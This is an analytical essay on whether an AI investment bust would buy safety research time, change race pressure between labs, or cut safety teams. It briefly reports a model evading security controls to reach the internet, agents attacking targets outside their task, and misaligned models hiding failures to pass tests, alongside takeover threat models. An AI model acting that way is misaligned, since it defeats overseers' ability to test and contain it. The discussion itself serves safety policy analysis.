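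So the most valuable months are probably those just before AI can automate its own research. Whether a bust would add time then depends on when it happens to start. A credit bust starting this winter would mostly reduce compute in 2028. In July, Kokotajlo forecast full automation of AI research for the end of 2028, and the reduction would come in time for that, but too late for the newer forecast of 2027. For someone who expects automation in 2035, most of the extra time would come years too early to matter much.

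### How much time is enough

Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk assumes labs would spend the time on alignment. Lifland replied in December that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland does not believe anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the research.

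Some of this difference is about standards. Cutting a 30% risk to 15% would be a great reduction, but the remaining risk would be far from "very small". Lifland also reads Amodei as believing that the right choices could make the risk very small without an international deal, however, and the two plainly disagree about that.

Neither gives a basis for its number of years. The limited evidence favours the longer estimate, at least for a solution that people could trust. A 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog said that solving the problem definitively "could easily take many years". Kokotajlo gives three reasons to expect this. A model that knows it is misaligned may hide the fact until it no longer needs to, so it can pass tests it should fail. Labs will probably have to stop and restart several times on the way to superintelligence, and each restart adds time. Safe methods may also be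 slower than unsafe ones.

Other estimates are even longer. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* leaves open whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research that can't be parallelized. A commenter on *The Checklist* wants perhaps five years or more between AI that can transform the economy and AI that is wildly superhuman. The AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread its development over about a decade, according to Axios' *First look*.

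I think the value of extra time depends mainly on whether alignment failures show up in tests. If they do, researchers learn something from every round of testing, and they can run many rounds in a year. If models conceal the failures, repeating the same tests mostly builds false confidence, and researchers have to spend the time developing new methods.

A simple formula turns these views into a value for a bust. Let N be the number of years that safety research needs, T the years it would have without a bust, and D the delay. The delay changes the outcome only if N falls in the gap it opens:

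gain in the chance of being ready = P(T < N ≤ T + D)

Suppose T is two years and D is 0.8 years, the delay left by a spending collapse after the catch-up growth worked out below. For someone who thinks N is equally likely to be anything from one to four years, the delay raises the chance of being ready from 33% to 60%. For someone who spreads N evenly from two to 20 years, it adds about four percentage points, and for someone sure that N is at least ten years, it adds nothing.

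So the people who want the longest slowdown have the least reason to welcome a bust for the research time alone, though they could still value it as a chance to arrange something longer. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping the share of compute that labs use to improve capabilities at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration as AI improves AI, by about a year. They think this delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to spend the year agreeing on a more durable regime.

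### Compute overhang

The time gained from a bust can also be lost when investment returns. During a bust, chip designers keep improving their designs, researchers keep having ideas, and failed companies sell their chips cheaply. This can build up a compute overhang, which is the amount by which labs could quickly raise their systems' capabilities, mainly by using more compute, if they had the money and the permission. When investors return, labs can combine the better designs, new ideas and cheap chips all at once.

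In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "hardware overhang" to mean the possibility that, when someone first writes human-level software, enough computers will already exist to run vast numbers of copies. In 2023, as calls to pause AI grew, people began using the term in its current sense, to mean that a pause would let chips and ideas accumulate and a sudden jump would follow.

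Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the argument that year to justify moving fast. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this an excuse, because Altman then rushed to build far more hardware. That is a fair point about Altman, but the argument could still be right whatever his reasons for using it.

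The most dramatic version comes from a commenter on the August 2023 essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”*. The commenter imagines a three-year pause in which chips become 64 times better value and algorithms improve by at least as much, for a combined gain of 4,096×. If labs also doubled their willingness to spend every year, that would multiply the gain by 8, and the first training run after the pause would effectively be about 32,000 times larger.

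These inputs are far too high. The 64× figure comes from assuming three chip generations in three years, each four times better than the last. At the 1.4× a year used earlier for cheaper compute, the gain over three years would be 2.7×. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved about 3.5× a year, but their model implies that this would fall to about 1.5× in a spending collapse. The inputs also have willingness to spend doubling every year, when in a bust it would fall.

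*Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that a pause would shrink nearly every input to progress, including chip research, factory construction, software tools and the number of people entering the field. Many of these steps also have to happen in order, so working through the backlog may take labs almost as long as the work would have taken without a pause. Another commenter objected that a pause on large training runs would leave most AI research untouched, since existing models already earn money. This objection would still partly apply in a bust, because customers would keep paying for AI and labs would keep experimenting with the chips they have.

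History offers little support for a full rebound. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by rapid growth back to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and did not resume properly until 1963, when the first record-breaking jet car began two years of very fast gains, but the record still did not quite reach its old trend.

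The car makers could catch up because engineers had improved jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market for engines. AI is a major part of the market for the chips it uses, so a bust would also cut funding for better chips.

One reader of AI Impacts replied that AI may be different because its bottleneck could be compute, which gets cheaper whether or not labs pause. That is probably right for a short pause, but the argument is weaker for a spending collapse in which chipmakers lose their best customers for two years.

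AI Impacts also suggests three reasons why rebounds are rare: governments seldom repeal a ban completely, investors who have lost their enthusiasm move elsewhere, and talented people change careers and are slow to come back. The first does not apply to a bust, since investors can return without new legislation. The other two apply more strongly, because a bust is itself a loss of enthusiasm.

### How much of the delay comes back

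AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens after a pause. Labs either jump to where they would have been without it, or resume at the old rate and stay behind permanently. It expects the real outcome to fall between the two, but closer to the second than people assume, because labs need the lessons from each training run to do the next one and the revenue from each model to fund its successor.

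A spending collapse leaves labs 1.4 years behind. Suppose their research compute then grows 6× a year for two years. In that time the labs make

2 × ln(6) / ln(4) = 2.6 years of normal progress

The labs gain 0.6 years on the old trend, which leaves a delay of 0.8 years. Comparing compute levels gives the same result. The labs had 2.25 times their starting compute when the bust ended, so two years of 6× annual growth take them to 81 times. Without a bust they would have reached 256 times, or 3.2 times as much, and closing that gap takes 0.8 years at normal growth.

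How much of the delay remains depends heavily on the rate of catch-up growth. After two years of growth at 5× a year, 13 months of the original 17 remain, and at 8× only five. Erasing the whole delay in two years would take almost 11× a year. A credit bust causes a delay of only four months, which growth of 6× a year would erase in about 14 months. A share-price fall causes no delay.

I think catch-up growth of 6× a year for two years is a generous assumption, mainly because there wouldn't be enough chips. If the leading labs had 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of the bust and the world's stock went back to growing 2.6× a year, one year of 6× growth would take their share to 92%. A second would require about twice as many chips as existed. The no-bust trend of 4× a year would also run out of chips in its third year, so I compare the two paths once the labs have reached whatever maximum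 share the market allows. Four years after the bust began, the world would have a third of the chips it would otherwise have had, a delay of about 14 months at 2.6× growth a year.

To beat that figure, chipmakers would have to expand faster than they did in the boom. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large power plant takes two to three years from plan to operation, and that the machines chip factories need take 12 to 18 months to deliver. But it also reports that xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. A rich firm can build quickly, but it still needs chips that someone else has made. I estimate that 10 to 14 of the 17 extra months from the spending collapse would survive catch-up growth.

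### When a steeper climb is worse than no bust

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to stop AI and later resume from a worse position, and prefers choosing the pace of progress to flatten the curve. A bust followed by catch-up growth instead flattens the curve first and steepens it later, perhaps just when the most dangerous models are being developed.

To compare the two effects, we define the final stretch as the last 12 months of normal progress before AI reaches a critical level. The table assumes 6× growth after the bust, except in the row where growth returns to 4×.

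| Case | Delay in reaching the critical level | Length of the final stretch |
|---|---|---|
| No bust, or a share-price fall | 0 months | 12 months |
| Credit bust, critical level reached once labs are back on trend | 0 months | 9 months |
| Spending collapse, then 4× growth | 17 months | 12 months |
| Spending collapse, critical level reached after two years of 6× growth | 10 months | 9 months |
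| Spending collapse that begins as the final stretch begins | 16 months | 28 months |

If the labs catch up fully, the credit bust adds nearly three months early on and takes the same amount from the end. If later months are worth more, that is a small loss compared with no bust. The loss disappears if growth merely returns to normal.

A spending collapse with strong catch-up adds 12.7 months before the final stretch and takes 2.7 months out of it. It harms safety overall only if a month in the final stretch is worth nearly five times as much as an earlier one. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests a ratio that high for 2023. I doubt it holds for 2027 or 2028, when researchers would already have capable models to study in the earlier months. Catch-up growth would have to be far steeper to change this, since even halving the final stretch to six months would require growth of 16× a year.

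A slowdown could also make a later intelligence explosion faster if chips keep accumulating. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, in which governments would hold back software while the stock of chips grew about a hundredfold by 2033. The project itself estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so if the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast as one before the deal.

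A bust leaves the opposite imbalance, because it holds back chips more than algorithms. By the same rule, an explosion that began at the end of the spending collapse, when labs have a seventh of the compute they would have had without a bust, would run about four times slower. Forethought leans towards pausing hardware first and letting software advance slowly, and a bust is a crude, unplanned version of that. The advantage fades as money returns. Better algorithms are also easier to steal or copy than data centers.

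How much steep catch-up growth matters also depends on how high the risk seems without it. Forethought points out that someone who expects an intelligence explosion to be almost certainly fatal loses little if it goes faster. But someone who expects a limited supply of chips to prevent an explosion, and puts the risk at 10%, could lose a great deal if a backlog of chips and ideas made one possible.

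### Early signs of catch-up growth

Idle chips would allow the fastest rebound, since a lab with money can rent them within days. Larsen and Dean propose that labs publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, including how much sits idle. Until such accounts exist, rental prices are the best substitute. Falling prices for older chips would mean that spare compute was building up. In autumn 2026 those prices were rising, so there was almost no spare compute.

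Half-built data centers could speed up catch-up growth, because a building that already has power needs only chips and can open long before a site where work has not begun. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) reported in October that a huge number of projects were falling through, but how far construction had got matters more than the number of projects. A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expects survivors such as Google to have their pick of failed rivals' researchers and almost-ready sites. Sales of such sites would be a clear warning that catch-up growth was coming and would show which companies were going to lead it.

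Local politics could keep this backlog small, because data centers that are never built cannot be filled with cheap chips later. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, note that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. They cite the analyst Paul Kedrosky's suggestion that the backlash might protect AI companies from building far more sites than the industry can support.

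Orders for chip-making equipment give the longest warning of a recovery. Only chipmakers that keep ordering through a bust will have the factories for a steep recovery about two years later. Financing also changes before chip deliveries do. If the AI debt issuance that Parekh tracked returned to its June level, the extra compute would probably follow a year or more later.

Unused ideas are the hardest part to see because labs keep their best algorithms secret. How quickly a lab's small models improve while its training compute stays flat is a rough measure. If a small model released during a bust matches the previous year's best model, ideas are accumulating, and the first large training run after funding returns will probably bring a bigger jump than you would predict from compute alone.

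## Judging whether companies would race less

A bust could also change how carefully labs behave, whatever it does to their speed. Race pressure is the incentive to take less care because a rival may build advanced AI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this incentive. A bust would change the number of labs, the gaps in their capabilities and the reward for winning, and the model helps to work out whether each change would raise or lower race pressure.

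### The racing model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, which is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

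Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Cutting safety by a tiny amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds x to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if µ is larger than e × n. More rivals and more enmity both lower s. A larger µ raises it, because skill then counts for more and corner-cutting for less.

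The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ and e are both 1:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |

These risks are far too high to read as forecasts, since the model has no regulators, lawsuits or second chances, but the comparisons between them are more useful. Going from five teams to two cuts the risk by 30 percentage points if the teams know nothing about each other, but by only 17 if they know everything. Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the second column to 67% for five teams and 42% for two.

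Knowing how close rivals are raises the risk, because a leader that sees one close behind has a reason to hurry. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up must drop its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then gets about s − Δ by winning, compared with s × (1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is better for the runner-up only if s × e is greater than Δ. The leader can therefore keep its safety level as high as Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

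Having fewer teams doesn't always make a race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot for winning, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a race with more teams.

### What a bust would change

A credit bust would remove some rivals. If one of the five leading American labs failed, the risk in the right-hand column would drop from 83% to 80%, and if two failed, to 75%. The risk would fall much further if only two labs were left, but that would take a much more severe shake-out. Having so few labs would also concentrate power, a drawback the model leaves out. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* defends competition partly because it helps to prevent such concentration.

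The gap between the leaders probably matters more than the number of labs. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling US frontier companies "rarely more than a few months apart". If abandoning every precaution would bring a lab's next model forward by six months, a three-month lead is a Δ of 0.5. With e at 1, the leader can then maintain half of complete safety.

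A lab whose research compute grows 2.5× in a year while a rival's grows 4× loses about four months to that rival. If the slower-growing lab started three months ahead, the two would be level after about nine months, when the model would leave no room for safety, and the rival would be only a month ahead after a year. If the rival had started three months ahead, its lead would grow to seven months over the year, enough for complete safety in the model. A credit bust therefore eases or intensifies the race depending on which lab is ahead when it begins.

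Anthropic, which had no rich parent company, was winning the race in September 2026 and had been profitable for two quarters, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Its later stock market listing leaves it better protected from a credit bust than most labs without such a parent. OpenAI lacks that protection, and Google could gain on OpenAI for as long as a bust lasted. A spending collapse that slowed every lab equally would leave the gaps between them about the same.

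Less investment would also reduce the reward for winning the race. Karpf blames much of the danger on companies racing to "win market share and attract investor cash". Suppose that being first and safe is worth 100 to a lab. Of that, 60 is commercial reward, and the lab would get the other 40 no matter who built safe AI. Then e is 0.6. If a bust halves the commercial reward to 30, e drops to 30/70, or 0.43. With five labs that know nothing about each other, the risk drops from 67% to 53%. Removing one lab instead would lower it to 58%, and removing two to 44%.

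### Firms with little left to lose

Finance theory suggests, by contrast, that a firm close to failure may take more risks. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in 1976 that the owners of an indebted firm have a reason to prefer risky projects, because they keep most of the gains and their creditors bear much of the loss.

Suppose a lab owes $50 billion next year. If it works carefully, it will be worth $40 billion, and its creditors will get all of it. A rushed launch has a 30% chance of making the lab worth $100 billion and a 70% chance of leaving it worth $10 billion. The launch is worse on average, at $37 billion against $40 billion, but it raises the owners' expected share from nothing to $15 billion and cuts the creditors' from $40 billion to $22 billion. In this example, neither the owners nor the creditors bear the harm that a badly tested model might do to the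 public.

The argument fits neoclouds, which carry heavy debt, better than labs, which have mostly raised money by selling shares. But a long contract to rent compute works much like a loan, because a lab that stops paying loses its chips. Funding rounds create the same temptation even without debt. If a lab has five months of cash and its next model needs three months of training and three of testing, it can't finish both before the money runs out. If investors will pay only for a finished model, the lab's managers may shorten the testing.

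In the racing model, near-bankruptcy pushes e towards 1 because the owners lose everything if a rival wins safely, just as they would in a disaster. But the founders and staff would also suffer the disaster itself, which should keep e lower for anyone at the lab who takes the danger seriously.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which they could choose safe or unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so a desperate lab's shortcuts could spread to well-funded labs. But the experiment is better evidence about labs that fall behind than about labs that run short of money, and unlike the players, the managers of a real lab answer to boards, regulators and their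 own researchers.

A weak lab's gamble may also be more dangerous than the racing model implies. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a reckless team in fourth place does harm only by frightening the leaders into taking more risks. But a real lab in fourth place can release a model good enough to help someone attack a power grid.

### Asking to slow down during a boom

In 2026, while money was plentiful, people at the leading labs repeatedly asked for help slowing down. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

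Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. SpaceX was conspicuously absent. In an early count on 28 July, which used LinkedIn for the size of each workforce, 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. The differences are hard to interpret because Google employs many people who don't work on frontier models, but they don't suggest that having a rich parent company makes staff keener to slow down.

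Companies then showed some restraint. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them got around its security controls and reached the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic's six-week training delay and 14-day waiting period followed on 30 November. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which delayed some launches. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that such choices lead competitors to do the same, because recruits tell the companies they turn down which safety practice led them to choose another employer.

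OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

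Labs may hold back when they can afford to. Anthropic announced its training delay less than two weeks after its record listing, when it had a great deal of new capital, according to *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. But OpenAI also stopped training in September, while it was burning cash.

A lab short of money might instead want a truce. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the reaction to the two announcements, includes an online commenter's charge that OpenAI wants a freeze before its cash runs out. The commenter offers no evidence, but the logic is sound. A limit on everyone's capabilities is worth most to a lab that can't keep up, but a rich rival would also have to agree to it and has the least to gain.

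Fear explains the timing of the September proposal better than either reading does. Amodei gave two reasons for the proposal: AI had begun to speed up its own development since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. A bust would weaken the first reason by slowing progress, so the labs might lose interest in an agreement just as it became easier to make one.

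### Whether an agreement would last

The racing model roughly estimates how much labs gain from an agreement and how much one gains by cheating. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) defines a team's expected payoff as the average safety level times its 1/n chance of winning, plus a share, 1 − e, of every rival's safe win. With five labs that don't know each other's capability, and with µ and e at 1, each lab keeps a safety level of 0.2 and expects 0.04. If all five agreed to complete safety, each would expect 0.20. But a lab that secretly cut its own safety to 0.6 would win about 60% of the time and expect 0.36.

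Armstrong and colleagues model a single race. We can see when an agreement would last by treating each generation of models as a new race and assuming that the other labs discover any cheating afterwards and never cooperate again. A lab then gains from cheating only if it is unlikely to survive until the next race.

| Enmity (e) | Payoff if all comply | Payoff when cheating | Payoff after the agreement ends | Cheating pays if the chance of survival is below |
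|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 10% |

In a bust, a solvent lab that sees a smaller commercial prize moves down this table to a row where it gains little by cheating. A failing lab moves up to the top row, and its chance of survival may be well below 50%. It would probably sign the truce, since it needs it most, and then cheat.

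Every frontier lab in the boom of 2026 was presumably above these thresholds, yet they had no binding agreement, so something other than money was missing. Part of the problem is legal. Amodei and at least one OpenAI signatory of the July statement both warned that competition rules are an obstacle. The rest is the difficulty of checking compliance. The thresholds assume that cheating is detected before the next race, and if it never is, a lab gains by cheating whatever its chance of survival. Checking also carries a risk in the model, because labs that know each other's capabilities race harder when they have no agreement.

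A lab loses less ground by waiting when money is scarce. With normal compute growth of 4× a year, a lab that waits six weeks alone gives its rivals a 17% head start. In a spending collapse, with growth of 1.5× a year, the head start is about 5%. A 60-day wait that looks reckless to investors during a boom might set a lab back very little in a year when nobody can afford a bigger training run.

The model implies that a fall in share prices would weaken the race slightly at most, since the labs and their budgets would stay the same. A credit bust would probably make racing worse while it lasted, because it would hit labs unequally, bringing some close to failure and giving their rich competitors little reason to sign an agreement. Some of that damage would reverse once the weakest labs were gone. A spending collapse should reduce race pressure, provided that it hits the richest labs too and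 no lab is near bankruptcy. An agreement made then would need someone in place to check compliance before investors came back. None of this covers rivalry between states, where *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common assumption that racing is each side's best choice.

The companies' voluntary steps may also be less valuable than they look. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety from the front of the race leads others to race too, and that Anthropic accepts a commercial cost for safety only some of the time. If that is right, a bust that ended the voluntary steps would harm safety less than it seems.

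### Signs that the judgement is wrong

The easiest test is to compare release dates. If labs that are short of money take more risks, the gaps between their releases should shorten after a funding shock, relative to the gaps at Google and Meta. But a shortage of compute lengthens the gaps by itself, so the time between the end of training and release is a better measure. Outsiders rarely know when training ended, though the embedded evaluators who now have employee-like access at Anthropic could record it.

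If cash-poor labs in a credit bust kept testing their models for as long as before, the gambling argument would be weaker than it looks here, and the bust would do less harm. If testing times shrank just as much at rich labs, something other than financial distress would be the cause, perhaps imitation.

Anthropic's next decision on its training delay will provide evidence much sooner. It has promised to extend the delay beyond January if it is unhappy with its progress on security and alignment. An extension while AI shares were still falling would count against the idea that labs show restraint only when investors are generous. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic also lengthened its 14-day wait towards the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

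The credit-bust judgement would be most clearly wrong if Google, which can fund itself from its own profits, accepted a binding limit while a competitor was running out of money. In the model, a rich lab has almost no reason to do that.

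## Checking what happens to safety teams when money is short

A company short of cash spends less on most things, including safety. For AI, the important question is whether labs cut safety work by a larger fraction than capabilities work. People who say that safety is "the first thing to go" are claiming that they do. Other industries have decades of data on money and safety, and the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023 offer a smaller but closer comparison.

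### Injuries, accidents and recalls

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from US workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the owners' company accounts. They compared each workplace with itself over time, adjusting for trends in its industry and state. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, injuries the next year rose by 5.6% of the average rate, and injuries that kept a worker off work for at least one day rose by 6.5%. Injuries did not predict later debt, so the accidents probably did not cause the borrowing.

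Companies choose how much debt they take on, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons outside their control: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the start of the financial crisis and the oil price swings of the 2000s. A one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow lowered injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%, and the effect was larger at companies with more debt. The three events affected largely unrelated groups of companies, so a hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results.

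Their explanation carries over to AI fairly well. Safety spending pays off slowly, and serious accidents are so rare that a manager can seldom prove that a particular expense prevented one. Few companies track what they spend on safety, so the data cover injuries, not budgets. The data suggest that companies short of money are less safe, but not that safety lost more funding than other departments did.

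Air travel is a closer match for rare, severe accidents. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) modeled accident counts for 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. A rise of 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) in an airline's operating margin was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. The basic estimate is imprecise (p ≈ 0.07), but it became larger and statistically stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own past. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because good managers produce both profits and safety.

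The link was strongest at small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. One possible reason is that the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, enforces its standards more strictly at big airlines. The public watches the frontier labs closely, as it does big airlines, but the labs have far more freedom to choose their own level of safety, so the small-airline result is probably the better guide to them.

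Some research on airlines suggests the opposite. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes an analysis of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 by the management researcher Peter Madsen. Airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their recent level, and each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, managers who fall short of their goals become more cautious because they want the company to survive.

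These findings can be consistent with Rose's, because Rose measured how profitable an airline was, while Madsen measured how far it was from its target, and an airline with thin margins may still be on target. Companies are presumably most tempted to skimp on safety when a small saving would determine whether they hit their target. A lab that has promised investors a milestone next month may therefore be more dangerous than one that already knows it needs a rescue.

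Bankruptcy can also ease the pressure to cut quality. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) tracked lost baggage and late flights as US airlines got into financial trouble, adjusting for the fact that bad service can itself cause the trouble. Service got worse when airlines were in distress but recovered once they were in bankruptcy. Baggage is a poor proxy for safety, but the pattern makes sense. A US company that files for bankruptcy can usually keep operating while a court holds off its creditors, so it has less reason to cut spending immediately. If AI labs behave the same way, safety work would suffer most in the months before they file.

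Recalls cover a wider range of products. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of failure, had more frequent and more serious recalls. Companies with more debt falling due as the financial crisis began also had more recalls. The best source for the size of the effect is an early draft of a related paper by the same economists, *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (2013), which used 816 US recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer goods from 2006 to 2010. A company had a 6.7% chance of a recall in an average year. The chance was 1.3 percentage points higher for a heavily indebted company (the 90th percentile) than for a lightly indebted one (the 10th), a difference of about a fifth of the average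 risk.

The same draft gives a reason to doubt that a shake-out would make the surviving labs more careful. Going from a competitive industry to a concentrated one also added 1.3 points, perhaps because customers of a dominant company have no alternative. Having fewer labs would reduce the pressure to race, but customers could also put less pressure on those that remain.

Lenders sometimes impose the cuts. Loans usually come with covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a set multiple of earnings. If a borrower breaks one, its lenders gain a say in how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became less safe after lenders gained this control, and attributes the change to pressure to cut costs. In a credit bust, this would affect neoclouds before labs. It still matters for AI safety because neoclouds run the machines that hold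 the labs' models, and cutting security spending would make those models easier to steal.

The effects in these studies are modest, with one standard deviation of debt or cash flow changing the rate of harm by roughly 5% to 12%. A lab in a credit bust would face a much bigger shock, but even three standard deviations would add 17% to 36% if the relationship stayed linear. That is worrying but far from a collapse of safety. Cohn and Wardlaw also mention that fast-growing companies may have more accidents because their staff are inexperienced and overworked. AI labs in 2026 fit that description, so a bust that slowed hiring might remove one source of mistakes while adding another.

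### The technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023

When technology shares fell in 2022, several large companies cut staff, and the cuts disproportionately affected teams that worked on ethics and harm. In September 2022, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in its products, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. Two months later it cut 13% of its workforce. Meta's shares lost nearly two thirds of their value that year, but the company still made a profit of $23 billion and raised its capital spending to $32 billion.

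Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts in January 2023, just under 5% of its staff. They included its whole ethics and society team, which an earlier reorganization had already reduced from about 30 people to seven, according to the newsletter Platformer. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets its internal rules, and said its overall spending on responsible AI was growing.

Both cases resemble a share-price fall more than a credit bust, because the companies had plenty of cash and kept building. They still closed small teams, so a share-price fall would probably do some harm to safety work, mostly by hurting small groups without a product of their own.

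Twitter was under financial pressure after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, which left it with about $13 billion of debt. Within days it laid off about half its staff, including nearly all of a team that studied the ethics of its algorithms. But Yoel Roth, then its head of trust and safety, said the layoffs took only about 15% of his department and affected front-line moderators least. Later cuts went deeper. In January 2024 Australia's online safety regulator reported that Twitter, by then renamed X, had 30% fewer trust and safety staff than before the purchase and 80% fewer trust and safety engineers. The company's total staff had shrunk by about 80%.

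Trust and safety as a whole was cut less than the rest of Twitter, which goes against the simple claim that safety is cut first. Moderators handle complaints that users and advertisers see the same day, while the engineers who build better tools for them and the researchers who study whether the algorithm is fair do work that nobody outside the company would miss for months.

### Cuts while money was plentiful

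OpenAI has also broken up safety teams when money was not short. In July 2023 it set up a superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, and three weeks later it disbanded a team that advised on its readiness for very capable AI. It broke up a small mission alignment team in February 2026, at the height of the boom.

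The compute promise would have been weak even if OpenAI had kept it in full. It covered 20% of a fixed stock, and if a company's compute triples every year, 20% of this year's chips is less than 7% of next year's. A promise of a fixed amount loses value in a boom but holds it in a bust, while a promised share grows and shrinks with the company.

Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, counts the end of the superalignment team among the signs that trying to make labs safer from the inside has already failed. On this view, a bust that shrinks safety teams destroys little of value and makes executives less able to fight outside restrictions. The argument depends on what the teams would achieve if the money kept coming. Anthropic moved technical staff to alignment work this winter, which suggests that a rich lab sometimes does add to safety. A lab in financial distress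 could hardly have spared those staff, but Anthropic could also reverse the move.

### Which safety work is most exposed

Pressure from customers, insurers and regulators protects parts of the safety budget. Business customers won't give a model access to their files if it leaks them. Insurers ask about security before they sell cover. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, keep them secure and report serious incidents, and it allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. The threat of a fine may do little at companies that expect to go bankrupt before they would have to pay it, which is where this protection is most needed.

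Some safety work also improves the product. Training models on people's ratings of their answers grew partly out of alignment research, and it helped turn language models into chatbots that people pay for. A lab is unlikely to cut that work to save money, although it might stop calling it safety and judge it only by its effect on sales.

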